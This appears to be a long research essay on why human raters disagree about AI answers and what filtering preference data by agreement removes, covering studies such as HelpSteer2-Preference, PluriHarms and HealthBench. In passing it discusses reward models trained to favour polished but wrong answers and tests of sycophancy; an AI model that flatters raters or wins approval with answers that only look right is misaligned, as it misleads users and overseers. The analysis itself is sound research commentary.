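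They conclude that ambiguity depends more on the design of the task than on the items, which may be too strong. With only two students per item, a careless score can make an ordinary item look ambiguous. The students also never repeated the same format, so we don't know how much the disputed items would have changed anyway. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding that ratings and rankings imply significantly different preferences for both human and AI annotators, which gives some support for a real effect of format. Either way, a developer who labels an item "ambiguous" after one round with two raters has learned little about it.

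No study appears to have directly measured whether calibration narrows what preference raters notice. Röttger and colleagues showed that guidelines can produce agreement, but they didn't test what raters stopped noticing. Parmar and colleagues showed that examples can reduce variety, but they studied what people write rather than how they rate. Developers could test for narrowing directly by planting flaws in answers, as with essays, and having raters judge those answers before and after calibration, while a comparison group judges them twice without calibration. Developers already slip items with known answers into raters' work, so this test would require few changes.

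## What are raters disagreeing about?

Developers and examiners who measure agreement usually treat disagreement as a fault in the raters or the instructions. William Smith, who directed placement testing for the University of Pittsburgh's composition program in the 1980s and early 1990s, began by checking whether his raters' disagreements were consistent. *Moving Beyond Holistic Scoring through Validity Inquiry* (O'Neill, 2003) describes his research.

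New students read a short passage and had two hours to write an essay about it. Two experienced teachers then independently assigned each student to one of three courses, or exempted them from all three. Course A was for students who had problems with both writing and reading, Course B was for students who had serious writing problems but no trouble reading, and Course C was the standard course. If the two teachers disagreed, a third decided.

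Smith had raters score some essays a second time without telling them, because they rated differently when they knew someone was testing them. Their disagreements were consistent, so they couldn't all have been careless errors.

The courses the raters taught explained part of the disagreement. Raters were most consistent about the course they had taught most recently. A teacher who had just taught Course C placed students in C more reliably than in B, and in B more reliably than in A. Recent teaching seemed to influence raters more than calibration did. Smith's raters differed in the kinds of student they knew, whereas Diederich's schools of thought differed in what they valued in an essay.

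Another part of the explanation was that some students, whom Smith called "tweeners", didn't fit any course. Placements can't be averaged the way an examiner averages a 3 and a 4, because there is no course halfway between B and C. Under the old system, a tweener's placement depended on which course the tie-breaking rater had last taught.

### Using the differences between raters

Smith's new system, the "expert model", used these differences. Each rater judged essays only for the course they had taught most recently, and either accepted the student or rejected them as too strong or too weak. If the rater accepted the student, another teacher of the same course read the essay; otherwise, a teacher of a different course did. For example, if a B teacher thought the student was too strong and a C teacher then thought the student was too weak, the student was a tweener. Tweeners took the higher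 of the two courses, except that those on the edge of exemption took Course C.

Fewer than 3% of students ended up in the wrong course. Tweeners failed no more often than their classmates, though their teachers still saw them as marginal.

Smith relied mostly on teachers' opinions in weeks 3 to 5 of a 15-week semester to decide which students were in the wrong course. Before then, teachers knew too little about their students, and later their opinions mostly matched the students' grades. The program previously relied on an essay from the first week of class, but teachers were reluctant to report misplaced students because they might receive another teacher's in exchange.

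O'Neill gives no comparable error rate for the old system, so it isn't clear how much the new one improved on it. The teachers who judged whether students fitted their courses came from the same program as the raters and may have shared their assumptions. Pittsburgh was also unusual because its teachers had an agreed approach to writing and taught only one course per semester. Smith left before he could test the system over several years. Still, he checked what happened to students after the rating, which agreement figures can't measure.

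### Why people prefer different answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two sets of preference pairs: MultiPref, which has 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

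The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten types, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Request has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
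| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Whether the AI is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

In one pair of answers, a user had asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request, so this is a contested case. In another pair, the user had asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one.

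Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in individual preference, not raters' mistakes. Their examples make it hard to dismiss every minority vote as an error, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, without asking the raters. When three of the researchers independently labelled the causes for 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A difference in length could explain why raters disagreed, but so could a careless click, and the recorded vote would be the same.

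The researchers also tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among raters. One model, trained on combined ratings from HelpSteer2, predicted each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. When raters agreed on the better answer, the model's scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points. The average gap was 1.34 when raters had strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. The model therefore treated a split vote more like agreement than like a tie.

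Training on every vote instead of the majority label didn't solve this on MultiPref. It mostly made the model less decisive about everything. The average probability it gave the winning answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The Bradley–Terry formula calls for a much smaller score gap after a 3–2 vote than after a 5–0 vote, but small gaps were not a sign of divided raters. A strongly split pair had a smaller gap than a pair without such a split only 46% of the time with majority labels and 44% with every vote, when guessing would give 50%.

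A likely reason is that a model that gives each answer a single number can't represent disagreement about that answer. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicts both an average and a spread for each answer. On MultiPref, it raised the figure to 62%, still a weak signal, and predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard model.

### Responses without opinions

Zhang and colleagues treat most votes as expressing a preference, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many don't. They draw on survey research, starting with Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such responses non-attitudes.

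People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose a treatment with a 90% survival rate but hesitate when the same treatment is described as having a 10% mortality rate. A constructed preference reflects something the person cares about, but different wording might have produced a different choice.

A developer might detect non-attitudes by asking raters the same question twice, and constructed preferences by rewording the question. Neither check would reveal that raters with firm preferences interpret "helpful" differently, because each rater could apply their own interpretation consistently.

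Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view.

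The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the sample can't show how common inconsistency is. The classification was also partly circular. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it isn't surprising that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes. Unstable opinions about greetings matter little to a developer. They would matter more on ethical, political or moral questions, but only four of the cases concerned these.

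Their other test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts that made the same request in different words, and found three pairs. People's two scores were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Wording clearly affected some people, though most were fairly steady. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference.

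### What happened when inconsistent raters were left out

The headline figures for filtering out inconsistent raters on PluriHarms both seem to overstate the filter's effect. The filter reportedly flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of the prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

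For the labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels flipped when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 flipped when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% matches the combined 28 out of 150, but filtering out inconsistent raters flipped only 17, or 11%. The researchers don't report how many labels would flip if they dropped a random half of raters, though some borderline labels presumably would.

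The researchers also used "inconsistent" in an unusual way. For each rater, they compared how much scores varied within a topic with how much they varied across random sets of that rater's scores. Suppose the prompts about weapons range from a question about a museum to a request for a bomb recipe. A rater who scores them from 5 to 100 may look inconsistent, while one who gives them all about 90 and varies more on other topics looks consistent. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful rater's scores should vary.

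The "consistent" raters also gave higher harm scores, perhaps partly because scores bunched near the top of a scale can't vary much. Demographic and psychological traits explained very little of the variation in inconsistency. In the researchers' statistical model, the topic accounts for about half of the remaining variation and the rater for about 11%. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that developers couldn't screen out the problem by avoiding particular kinds of people. They leave open whether filtering on inconsistency would improve a reward model.

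Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that a developer can learn very little about anyone's values from some responses. A single round of ratings isn't enough to identify those responses.

### Disagreeing with yourself

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then tested their models on only the "much better" comparisons.

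Self-agreement gives a useful benchmark for agreement between people. If two raters had identical tendencies on every pair, they would agree with each other exactly as often as each agreed with themselves. Suppose both choose the warmer answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, with independent slips. Then their agreement is:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

If two people agreed on 68% of these comparisons, that would be no evidence that they wanted different things. Agreement of only 55% would begin to suggest that they did. The 68% rate at which people repeated their own choices is a rough estimate, since with 75 comparisons the true rate could easily be 60% or 75%, and people may have remembered some of their earlier choices. Still, if a developer reports agreement between raters without repeating any items, readers can't tell whether raters disagree because they have different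 standards or because each rater's choices vary.

Some raters seem to have stable standards of their own. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pair again, their rating never changed by more than one point. But chance-corrected agreement between people was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. The repeat ratings aren't directly comparable with these agreement scores, because it is easy to stay within one point on a five-point scale, and different people's ratings may often have been that close too.

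The kind of disagreement a developer removes matters. Suppose one rater repeats her own choices 95% of the time but agrees with the majority only 55% of the time, because she rejects any medical answer that doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. Another rater also agrees with the majority 55% of the time, but he is tired and repeats his own choices only 55% of the time. Dropping him mostly removes noise, while dropping her removes a view about medical advice. She may be wrong, and the developer may want to overrule her, but doing so is a decision about how the chatbot should behave.

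### Mistakes, vague rules and different values

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons why raters disagree about safety. Raters may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge only the AI's response. The policy may be vague, for example about whether a ban on offensive language covers quoting it in a lesson. Or raters may have different values. A majority vote treats all three alike, although better training can reduce mistakes, clearer wording can fix vague rules, and different values call for a decision about whose views to include.

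In practice, it is hard to tell whether raters disagree because a rule is vague or because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that AI answers should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies this rule has to choose whose understanding of those words should count.

Asking raters for their reasons may not help much, since people often justify a decision after making it, as Lumley's essay raters did. Oesterling and colleagues instead inferred each rater's rules from their labels. They used a language model to list 483 safety-related concepts, marked which appeared in each text, and fitted a simple model of which concepts led each rater to call a text unsafe. These models predicted more than 80% of AI raters' labels. A developer could use them to see that one rater reacts to any mention of drugs while another doesn't,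 but not to determine which rater is right.

Clearer wording can also produce agreement about something nobody wanted to measure. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how researchers at UCLA sorted television shows by type of violence and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders agreed well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. That grouping might be fine for recording whether people get hit, but it was a poor guide to what viewers consider violent.

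Kraus and Kroll recommend resolving disagreement when a task has an observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, and keeping it when raters have to draw on their own beliefs. This is sensible, but rating a single AI answer can involve both kinds of judgment. In the syrup example, there is a correct dose, but how much reassurance to give is partly a matter of taste.

### How much disagreement follows group lines

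If raters disagree because they have had different experiences, people with similar backgrounds should agree more with each other. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, tested this with 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and people from at least 20 groups rated each image. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, partly because the researchers favored images that had divided earlier raters.

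The groups differed slightly. When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnic gaps narrowed when people rated how harmful others would find the image. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also reports higher average harm scores from women on both questions.

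Raters within a group also disagreed with each other. Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with outsiders, so a score of 1 means members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and men 0.98. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest score, 1.39. If that group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, its internal agreement would be only about 0.33.

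Small average differences between groups of raters can change whether particular images are flagged. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, a size a developer might use. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed. A developer who looked only at overall averages could easily miss these images, which make up about 6% of the category.

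In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues also found that raters' traits explained little of the variation in harm ratings. Demographic and psychological traits accounted for 2.3% of it, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. The 2.3% understates how much traits contribute to disagreement about any one prompt, because much of the total variation was between prompts, which raters' traits couldn't explain. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

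Some apparent group differences may come from a few individuals. If a dataset has only a handful of older raters and two of them are very harsh, older people in general will look harsh. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, allowed for each rater's personal harshness when they analysed ratings of hateful and offensive comments. In the two datasets they analysed in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself, though an earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects. A few combinations did matter. In one dataset, for instance, hateful words affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. Their method pushes small effects towards zero, so small group differences could still exist.

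Groups may also differ in how harshly they use the same scale, as essay raters do, so a difference in scores needn't mean a difference in values. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether a group's higher scores go with more severe content.

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against predicting an individual's ratings from their group. In the image ratings, the probabilities were as close to even as 0.55 and 0.57, so a developer who recruited one person from each group could easily get the opposite of the group's average view.

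Differences between the groups that researchers measured don't explain most of the disagreement in these studies. The rest could come from stable personal views, passing moods or guesses, and the PluriHarms ratings can't separate these because nobody rated the same prompt twice. Having the same 100 people rate the same prompts again would show how much of the disagreement between them comes from individuals rating inconsistently.

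## What does filtering by agreement remove?

Instead of dropping raters, a developer can drop the preference pairs they disagree about. A label is usually more likely to be right if every rater chose it. It is harder to see which pairs the filter removes and which mistakes it leaves in.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, and one answer in each pair is better than the other. Three raters judge every pair independently. Each rater picks the better answer 90% of the time on the 700 easy pairs, 60% of the time on the 200 difficult pairs, and 30% of the time on the 100 deceptive pairs. The developer keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree.

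For a difficult pair, the chance that all three raters are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.4³ = 0.064. So the filter keeps 28% of the difficult pairs, or 56. The table also gives the result if the developer keeps every pair and uses the majority's choice as the label.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Wrong labels under majority vote | Unanimous pairs | Wrong labels among these |
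|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 20 | 511 | 1 |
| Difficult | 200 | 70 | 56 | 13 |
| Deceptive | 100 | 78 | 37 | 34 |
| All | 1,000 | 168 | 604 | 48 |

Filtering cuts the share of wrong labels from 17% to 8%, but it also discards 396 pairs, 275 of which had a correct majority label. A developer with more pairs than it needs might accept this loss.

After filtering, difficult pairs fall from 20% of the data to 9%, and deceptive pairs account for 72% of the wrong labels, up from 47%. Of the deceptive pairs that remain, 93% have the wrong label. The filter removes more than half of the wrong labels on deceptive pairs, but it removes a larger share of the correct ones, cutting them from 22 to 3. A reward model would then be trained on 34 deceptive pairs in which the attractive bad answer wins and 3 in which it loses.

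A stricter filter would strengthen this effect. If five raters all had to agree, only 4% of the surviving labels would be wrong, but 89% of those wrong labels would be on deceptive pairs.

I made these numbers up, and real pairs don't come in three uniform groups. The example also leaves out contested cases, where there may be no wrong label to remove. Its most important assumption is that the raters judge independently. Suppose instead that half the time the three raters make a single shared judgment, perhaps because they all noticed the same feature, and otherwise judge independently as before. Then the filter keeps 802 pairs and 17% of their labels are wrong, compared with 19% under majority voting by the same raters. The filter barely lowers the error rate because it now also keeps easy pairs on which the raters all made the same mistake.

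The number of deceptive pairs the filter removes also depends on how strongly they mislead raters. If each rater judged only 10% of deceptive pairs correctly, the filter would keep 73% of them, the same share as it keeps of easy pairs.

### The three closest votes

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA filtered preference data by agreement. Three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the researchers averaged the three votes closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of pairs because even those three votes spanned more than two points, then 22% of the remainder because the average rounded to zero. That left 7,118 of roughly 10,000 pairs.

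Weighted kappa was 0.489 for the raw votes, 0.843 after the first two steps, and 0.878 after the last. Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability.

A filter like this would produce a high kappa even from random votes. Suppose three raters choose among the six options by rolling dice. All three favour the same answer on a quarter of the pairs, and only those pairs remain after both cuts. On those pairs, weighted kappa is about 0.86 if disagreement is counted in points on the scale, or 0.77 if the six options are treated as evenly spaced. NVIDIA's filtered kappa of 0.878 is therefore mostly a result of the filter. Its raters clearly did better than dice, but the evidence for that is their raw kappa of 0.489, since dice would give a raw kappa of about zero.

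With three raters per pair, the filter amounts to the unanimity rule in the 1,000-pair example. With five, it is much more lenient. At least three will always favour the same answer, and their votes can't differ by more than two points, so the first cut never removes anything.

Suppose five raters judge the syrup question again, and three give the warm answer 3, 3 and 2. The other two calculate the dose and give −3 each, because the warm answer would double a toddler's dose. The filter discards their two votes as outliers, and the warm answer enters the data as "much better", with three votes in near-perfect agreement. If only three raters had judged the pair, two from the first group and one from the second, the filter would have dropped it, so hiring more raters let a disputed pair through.

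*HelpSteer3-Preference* applies the same procedure to a larger dataset and reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 over 40,476 samples. It credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering. It justifies removing large disagreements on the grounds that either the task was too subjective or raters missed important aspects of the answers. The second is an odd reason to discard a pair, because if some raters missed something, others may have caught it, and their votes are worth re-examining.

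In the same dataset, raters can mark a pair "neither response is valid", and a single such vote removes the pair. A lone rater can therefore remove a pair if she thinks both answers are bad, but she may be outvoted if she sees that only the popular answer is bad.

### Criteria that several doctors endorsed

Developers can filter test criteria, as well as training pairs, by agreement. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how models handle health conversations, has a subset called Consensus, which OpenAI labels "Validated by 2+ physicians". The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the subset's criteria as highly validated. Another subset, Hard, contains 1,000 cases that most models failed.

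The scores OpenAI published for its GPT-5 generation of models, by now an old one, look very different on the two subsets:

| Model | Full HealthBench | Consensus | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 59.8% | 92.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 64.1% | 96.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 67.2% | 95.7% | 46.2% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-thinking are 7 points apart on Consensus and 46 points apart on Hard. The smaller GPT-5 model even scores slightly higher than the larger one on Consensus. Some of this contrast is by design, since Hard consists of cases that models fail. Criteria that several doctors endorse may also cover basic requirements that any decent answer meets. Those are worth testing, because failing one is probably serious. But a developer who relied on Consensus alone would have seen little difference between models that differ a great deal on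 hard cases.

Physicians can also agree that a criterion matters but disagree on whether an answer meets it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who applied 34 consensus criteria to AI answers. Two physicians judged most cases. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, even though the criteria had already passed the consensus filter. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians judging at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases.

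Choosing better criteria wouldn't remove much of the disagreement between physicians. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variation in their pass-or-fail judgments, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones, though the method partly produces this pattern because it used the same votes to measure an answer's quality.

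A second filter that kept only the unanimous cases would remove a larger share of some kinds of medical judgment than of others. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about whether the AI sought the context it needed, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 19.2% of those about hedging.

Many of those disputes may be fixable. When a prompt lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were 2.55 times those for a prompt with no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty had no effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, but where it caused the split, adding it would be better than deleting the case. In some cases adding it would also be a mistake, because real patients leave things out and a good answer asks about them.

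### The evidence for filtering

Several experiments have found that models improve when trained on less disputed data. The most direct is in HelpSteer2-Preference. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on filtered data, and it scored 93.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two answers. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the 10% of pairs with widely spread votes, and to 92.3 when they also used every vote instead of the three closest together.

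The gain extended to harder items. On Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench that compares good answers with great ones, the three scores were 85.7, 84.2 and 82.2. This goes against the simplest version of the worry about filtering. However, the differences are small, and the researchers used RewardBench scores to choose which saved version of each model to report.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used Anthropic's preference data, which has only one label per pair, so they couldn't measure agreement between raters. They trained a reward model on all the data, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. As a check, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest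 gaps and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

The researchers then used the filtered data to train chatbots, and GPT-4 compared the chatbots' answers with the ones raters had preferred. A Llama-2 model won 89.8% of the time when its reward model was trained on the top 60% of pairs, compared with 80.1% for all the data and 80.5% for a random subset. Two other models also improved. The researchers found it best to keep between 50% and 60% of the pairs. Performance generally fell as they cut the data further, down to 40%, and they think this was because the reward model had learned "a relatively simplified preference". That sounds a lot like narrowing, though they didn't check which features the model had stopped using.

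One advantage of this filter over a vote is that it ignores the direction of the gap, so it can keep a pair even when the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher. If most raters are misled by polish, the rare label that favours a plain, correct answer might stay in the data.

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used votes by eight public reward models to clean the same Anthropic data. On 7% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the human label, and on another 19%, between one and three did. The researchers had three people re-examine 160 pairs from across the range of model agreement. Where all eight models and the new annotators rejected the original label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one case, a user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original rater preferred a reply that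 suggested board games.

Yeh and colleagues flipped the labels that all eight models rejected, but kept many pairs on which people seemed to disagree because of taste. GPT-4o judged the resulting chatbot at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. That figure counts ties, so two equally good chatbots that sometimes tied would also score above 50%.

A later comparison of 13 cleaning methods, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), supports removing pairs over flipping their labels. On all four datasets, the best average reward came from removing pairs when most of six reward models disagreed with the label. A separate reward model computed the scores, and it may favor the same kinds of responses as those six.

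Their results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, are harder to explain. Removing the labels that most of the six models rejected raised the average reward from 6.3 to 8.5, but removing only the labels that all six rejected lowered it to 3.3. The second filter removes a subset of what the first removes, presumably the clearest errors, so it is hard to see why it would lower the reward so much when removing more labels raises it. Training may vary a lot from run to run, in which case some of the gains in this comparison are also due to chance.

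### When difficult pairs do harm

The strongest argument for dropping difficult pairs is that some correctly labelled pairs are beyond what a model can learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. To measure difficulty, they trained models on half of the pairs and checked how badly those models predicted the labels in the other half. Then they trained new chatbots on the easier pairs only.

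Training a Mistral model on the easier half of the pairs instead of all of them raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 test from 12.5% to 28.9%, or from 15.1% to 27.1% after a correction for answer length. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, so wrong labels were probably not the main reason the harder pairs hurt performance, although some of the very hardest did look mislabelled. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall had correct labels but needed skills such as long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino.

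"Difficult" here means difficult for a model to predict, and people may not disagree about the same examples. Raters could all agree about a sum that a small model gets wrong. They could also all be misled by the same polished answer, and a model would learn that preference easily. The study is therefore good evidence against training small models on everything, but only indirect evidence for filtering by human agreement.

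It also suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Today's leading models are far more capable than either, so a developer who applied the rule of keeping the easiest half to one of them might discard pairs that the model could use.

All four models tested also scored lower on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, when trained on the easier half of the data than when trained on all of it. Mistral's score fell from 30.4 to 14.5. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the missing difficult examples and partly to formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the scoring didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6.

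### What counts as an improvement

Whether a filter seems to help depends on the test, and a test may share the filter's blind spots. These are the tests behind the main gains:

| Filter | Reported gain | Test | Had anyone filtered the test by agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, spread of votes | 92.7 to 93.7 | RewardBench | Not by rater votes, but its makers removed wrong labels by hand |
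| Lin and colleagues, score gap | 80.1% to 89.8% wins (Llama-2) | Randomly drawn Anthropic test items, judged by GPT-4 | No |
| Yeh and colleagues, eight models' votes | 77% wins or ties | 100 Anthropic test prompts, judged by GPT-4o | No |
| Yeh and colleagues, eight models' votes | 72% to 83% accuracy | Each model's own test set | Apparently yes, for the 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, prediction difficulty | 12.5% to 28.9% wins (Mistral) | AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | No |

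The fourth row is the least convincing, because it seems the second model was tested on cleaner data. In the 1,000-pair example, a reward model that always prefers the better answer would score 83% against the majority labels on all the pairs, but 92% if it were tested only on the unanimous pairs.

A reward model that gets every easy and difficult pair right but every deceptive pair wrong would score 89% on the full set and 97% on the unanimous pairs. It would beat the perfect model on both, because its wrong answer is scored as correct on each deceptive pair where the raters also chose the wrong answer. So an unfiltered test set isn't enough if the same kind of rater supplied its labels.

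The win-rate tests avoid this problem because they have no human labels to match, but they depend on an AI judge, which may have its own weaknesses. AlpacaEval 2 is also fairly easy. Wang and colleagues describe its prompts as straightforward tasks, such as recommendations and open-ended writing. Gains on it reflect some real improvement, but a developer can learn little from them about answers that only look right.

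GPT-4 supplied some of RewardBench's Chat-Hard labels, which favours reward models that learned from GPT-4's judgments. HelpSteer3-Preference reports that in RewardBench's maths section, the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones put it after a different marker. A reward model could therefore pick the right answer by its layout, without doing any maths.

TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, is the closest this group has to a test of deceptive cases. Gao and colleagues ran it on their four models. Compared with training on all the data, training on the easier half lowered the score by 1 to 2 points for three models and raised it by 3 for the fourth. These results show no clear harm, but also no improvement comparable to the one on AlpacaEval 2.

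### Keeping the disputed pairs

A developer can give disputed pairs less influence without deleting them. Wang and colleagues weighted each training pair by how strongly raters preferred the winner on average, so narrow preferences counted for less. Compared with equal weights, this raised the score on Chat-Hard from 80.3 to 83.5 and on RewardBench's safety section from 90.5 to 93.2. They had already removed the most disputed pairs, so the result doesn't show that weighting could replace the filter.

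Methods gentler than removing half the pairs did little in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Removing half the pairs raised Mistral's win rate from 12.5% to 28.9%, but treating every label as having a 40% chance of being wrong raised it only to 12.7%, and flipping the labels that a reward model rejected raised it to 13.1%. Keeping complicated material can evidently help too. One method in Yeh and Li's comparison ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. It raised the average reward from 6.0 to 6.7 on Anthropic's data and from 6.3 to 7.0 on PKU-SafeRLHF, though it barely helped or slightly hurt on the other two datasets.

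Zhang and colleagues used their reward model, which predicts how much opinions will vary, to find prompts to remove from a test. They found prompts on which AI judges gave models lower scores for refusing unsafe requests or for asking for clarification of unclear ones. Removing those prompts means models no longer lose points for such caution, but the test also no longer measures whether they are cautious at the right times.

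### What happens to safety

Filtering by agreement can remove safety data disproportionately. Yeh and colleagues' method deletes the 31% of harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's data on which only one to three of eight models agreed with the human label, but no helpfulness pairs. The researchers removed these pairs because both answers were often bad. If two replies both explain how to cheat in an exam, for example, forcing someone to pick the less harmful one produces a more or less arbitrary label. They recommend letting raters mark both answers as bad, so that those pairs could be removed without also removing close calls between an acceptable answer and a harmful one.

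Lin and colleagues come closest to testing the effect on safety. With their filter, the Llama-2 chatbot's win rate on harmlessness prompts rose from 85.9% to 93.4%, and Mistral's rose from 68.0% to 84.4%. But Mistral's win rate also rose to 76.6% when they discarded 40% of the data at random, so about half of its improvement may not have depended on which pairs they removed. The filtered win rates are also the best results from several filter settings.

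They tested their Llama-2 reward models for sycophancy and a set of risky tendencies. The results fluctuated with the amount of data, but the filtered models showed somewhat less of the unwanted behaviour overall, which is mildly reassuring about the filter. However, the filter removes pairs with small score gaps, and Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often give large gaps to pairs that people sharply disagree about, so it would have kept many disputed pairs.

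None of these experiments isolates how removing the pairs that human raters dispute affects safety-relevant behaviour. HelpSteer2-Preference has the right kind of filter, with several human votes per pair, but NVIDIA had already excluded unsafe prompts and answers, so the raters had no dangerous requests to disagree about. MultiPref would be a better dataset for this test, since it has four votes per pair and many of its disputes concern safety or how to refuse. Researchers could train one model on the pairs its raters agree about and another on an equally large random sample, then test both on an expert-checked set of harmful requests and plausible wrong answers.

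## When do raters agree on the wrong answer?

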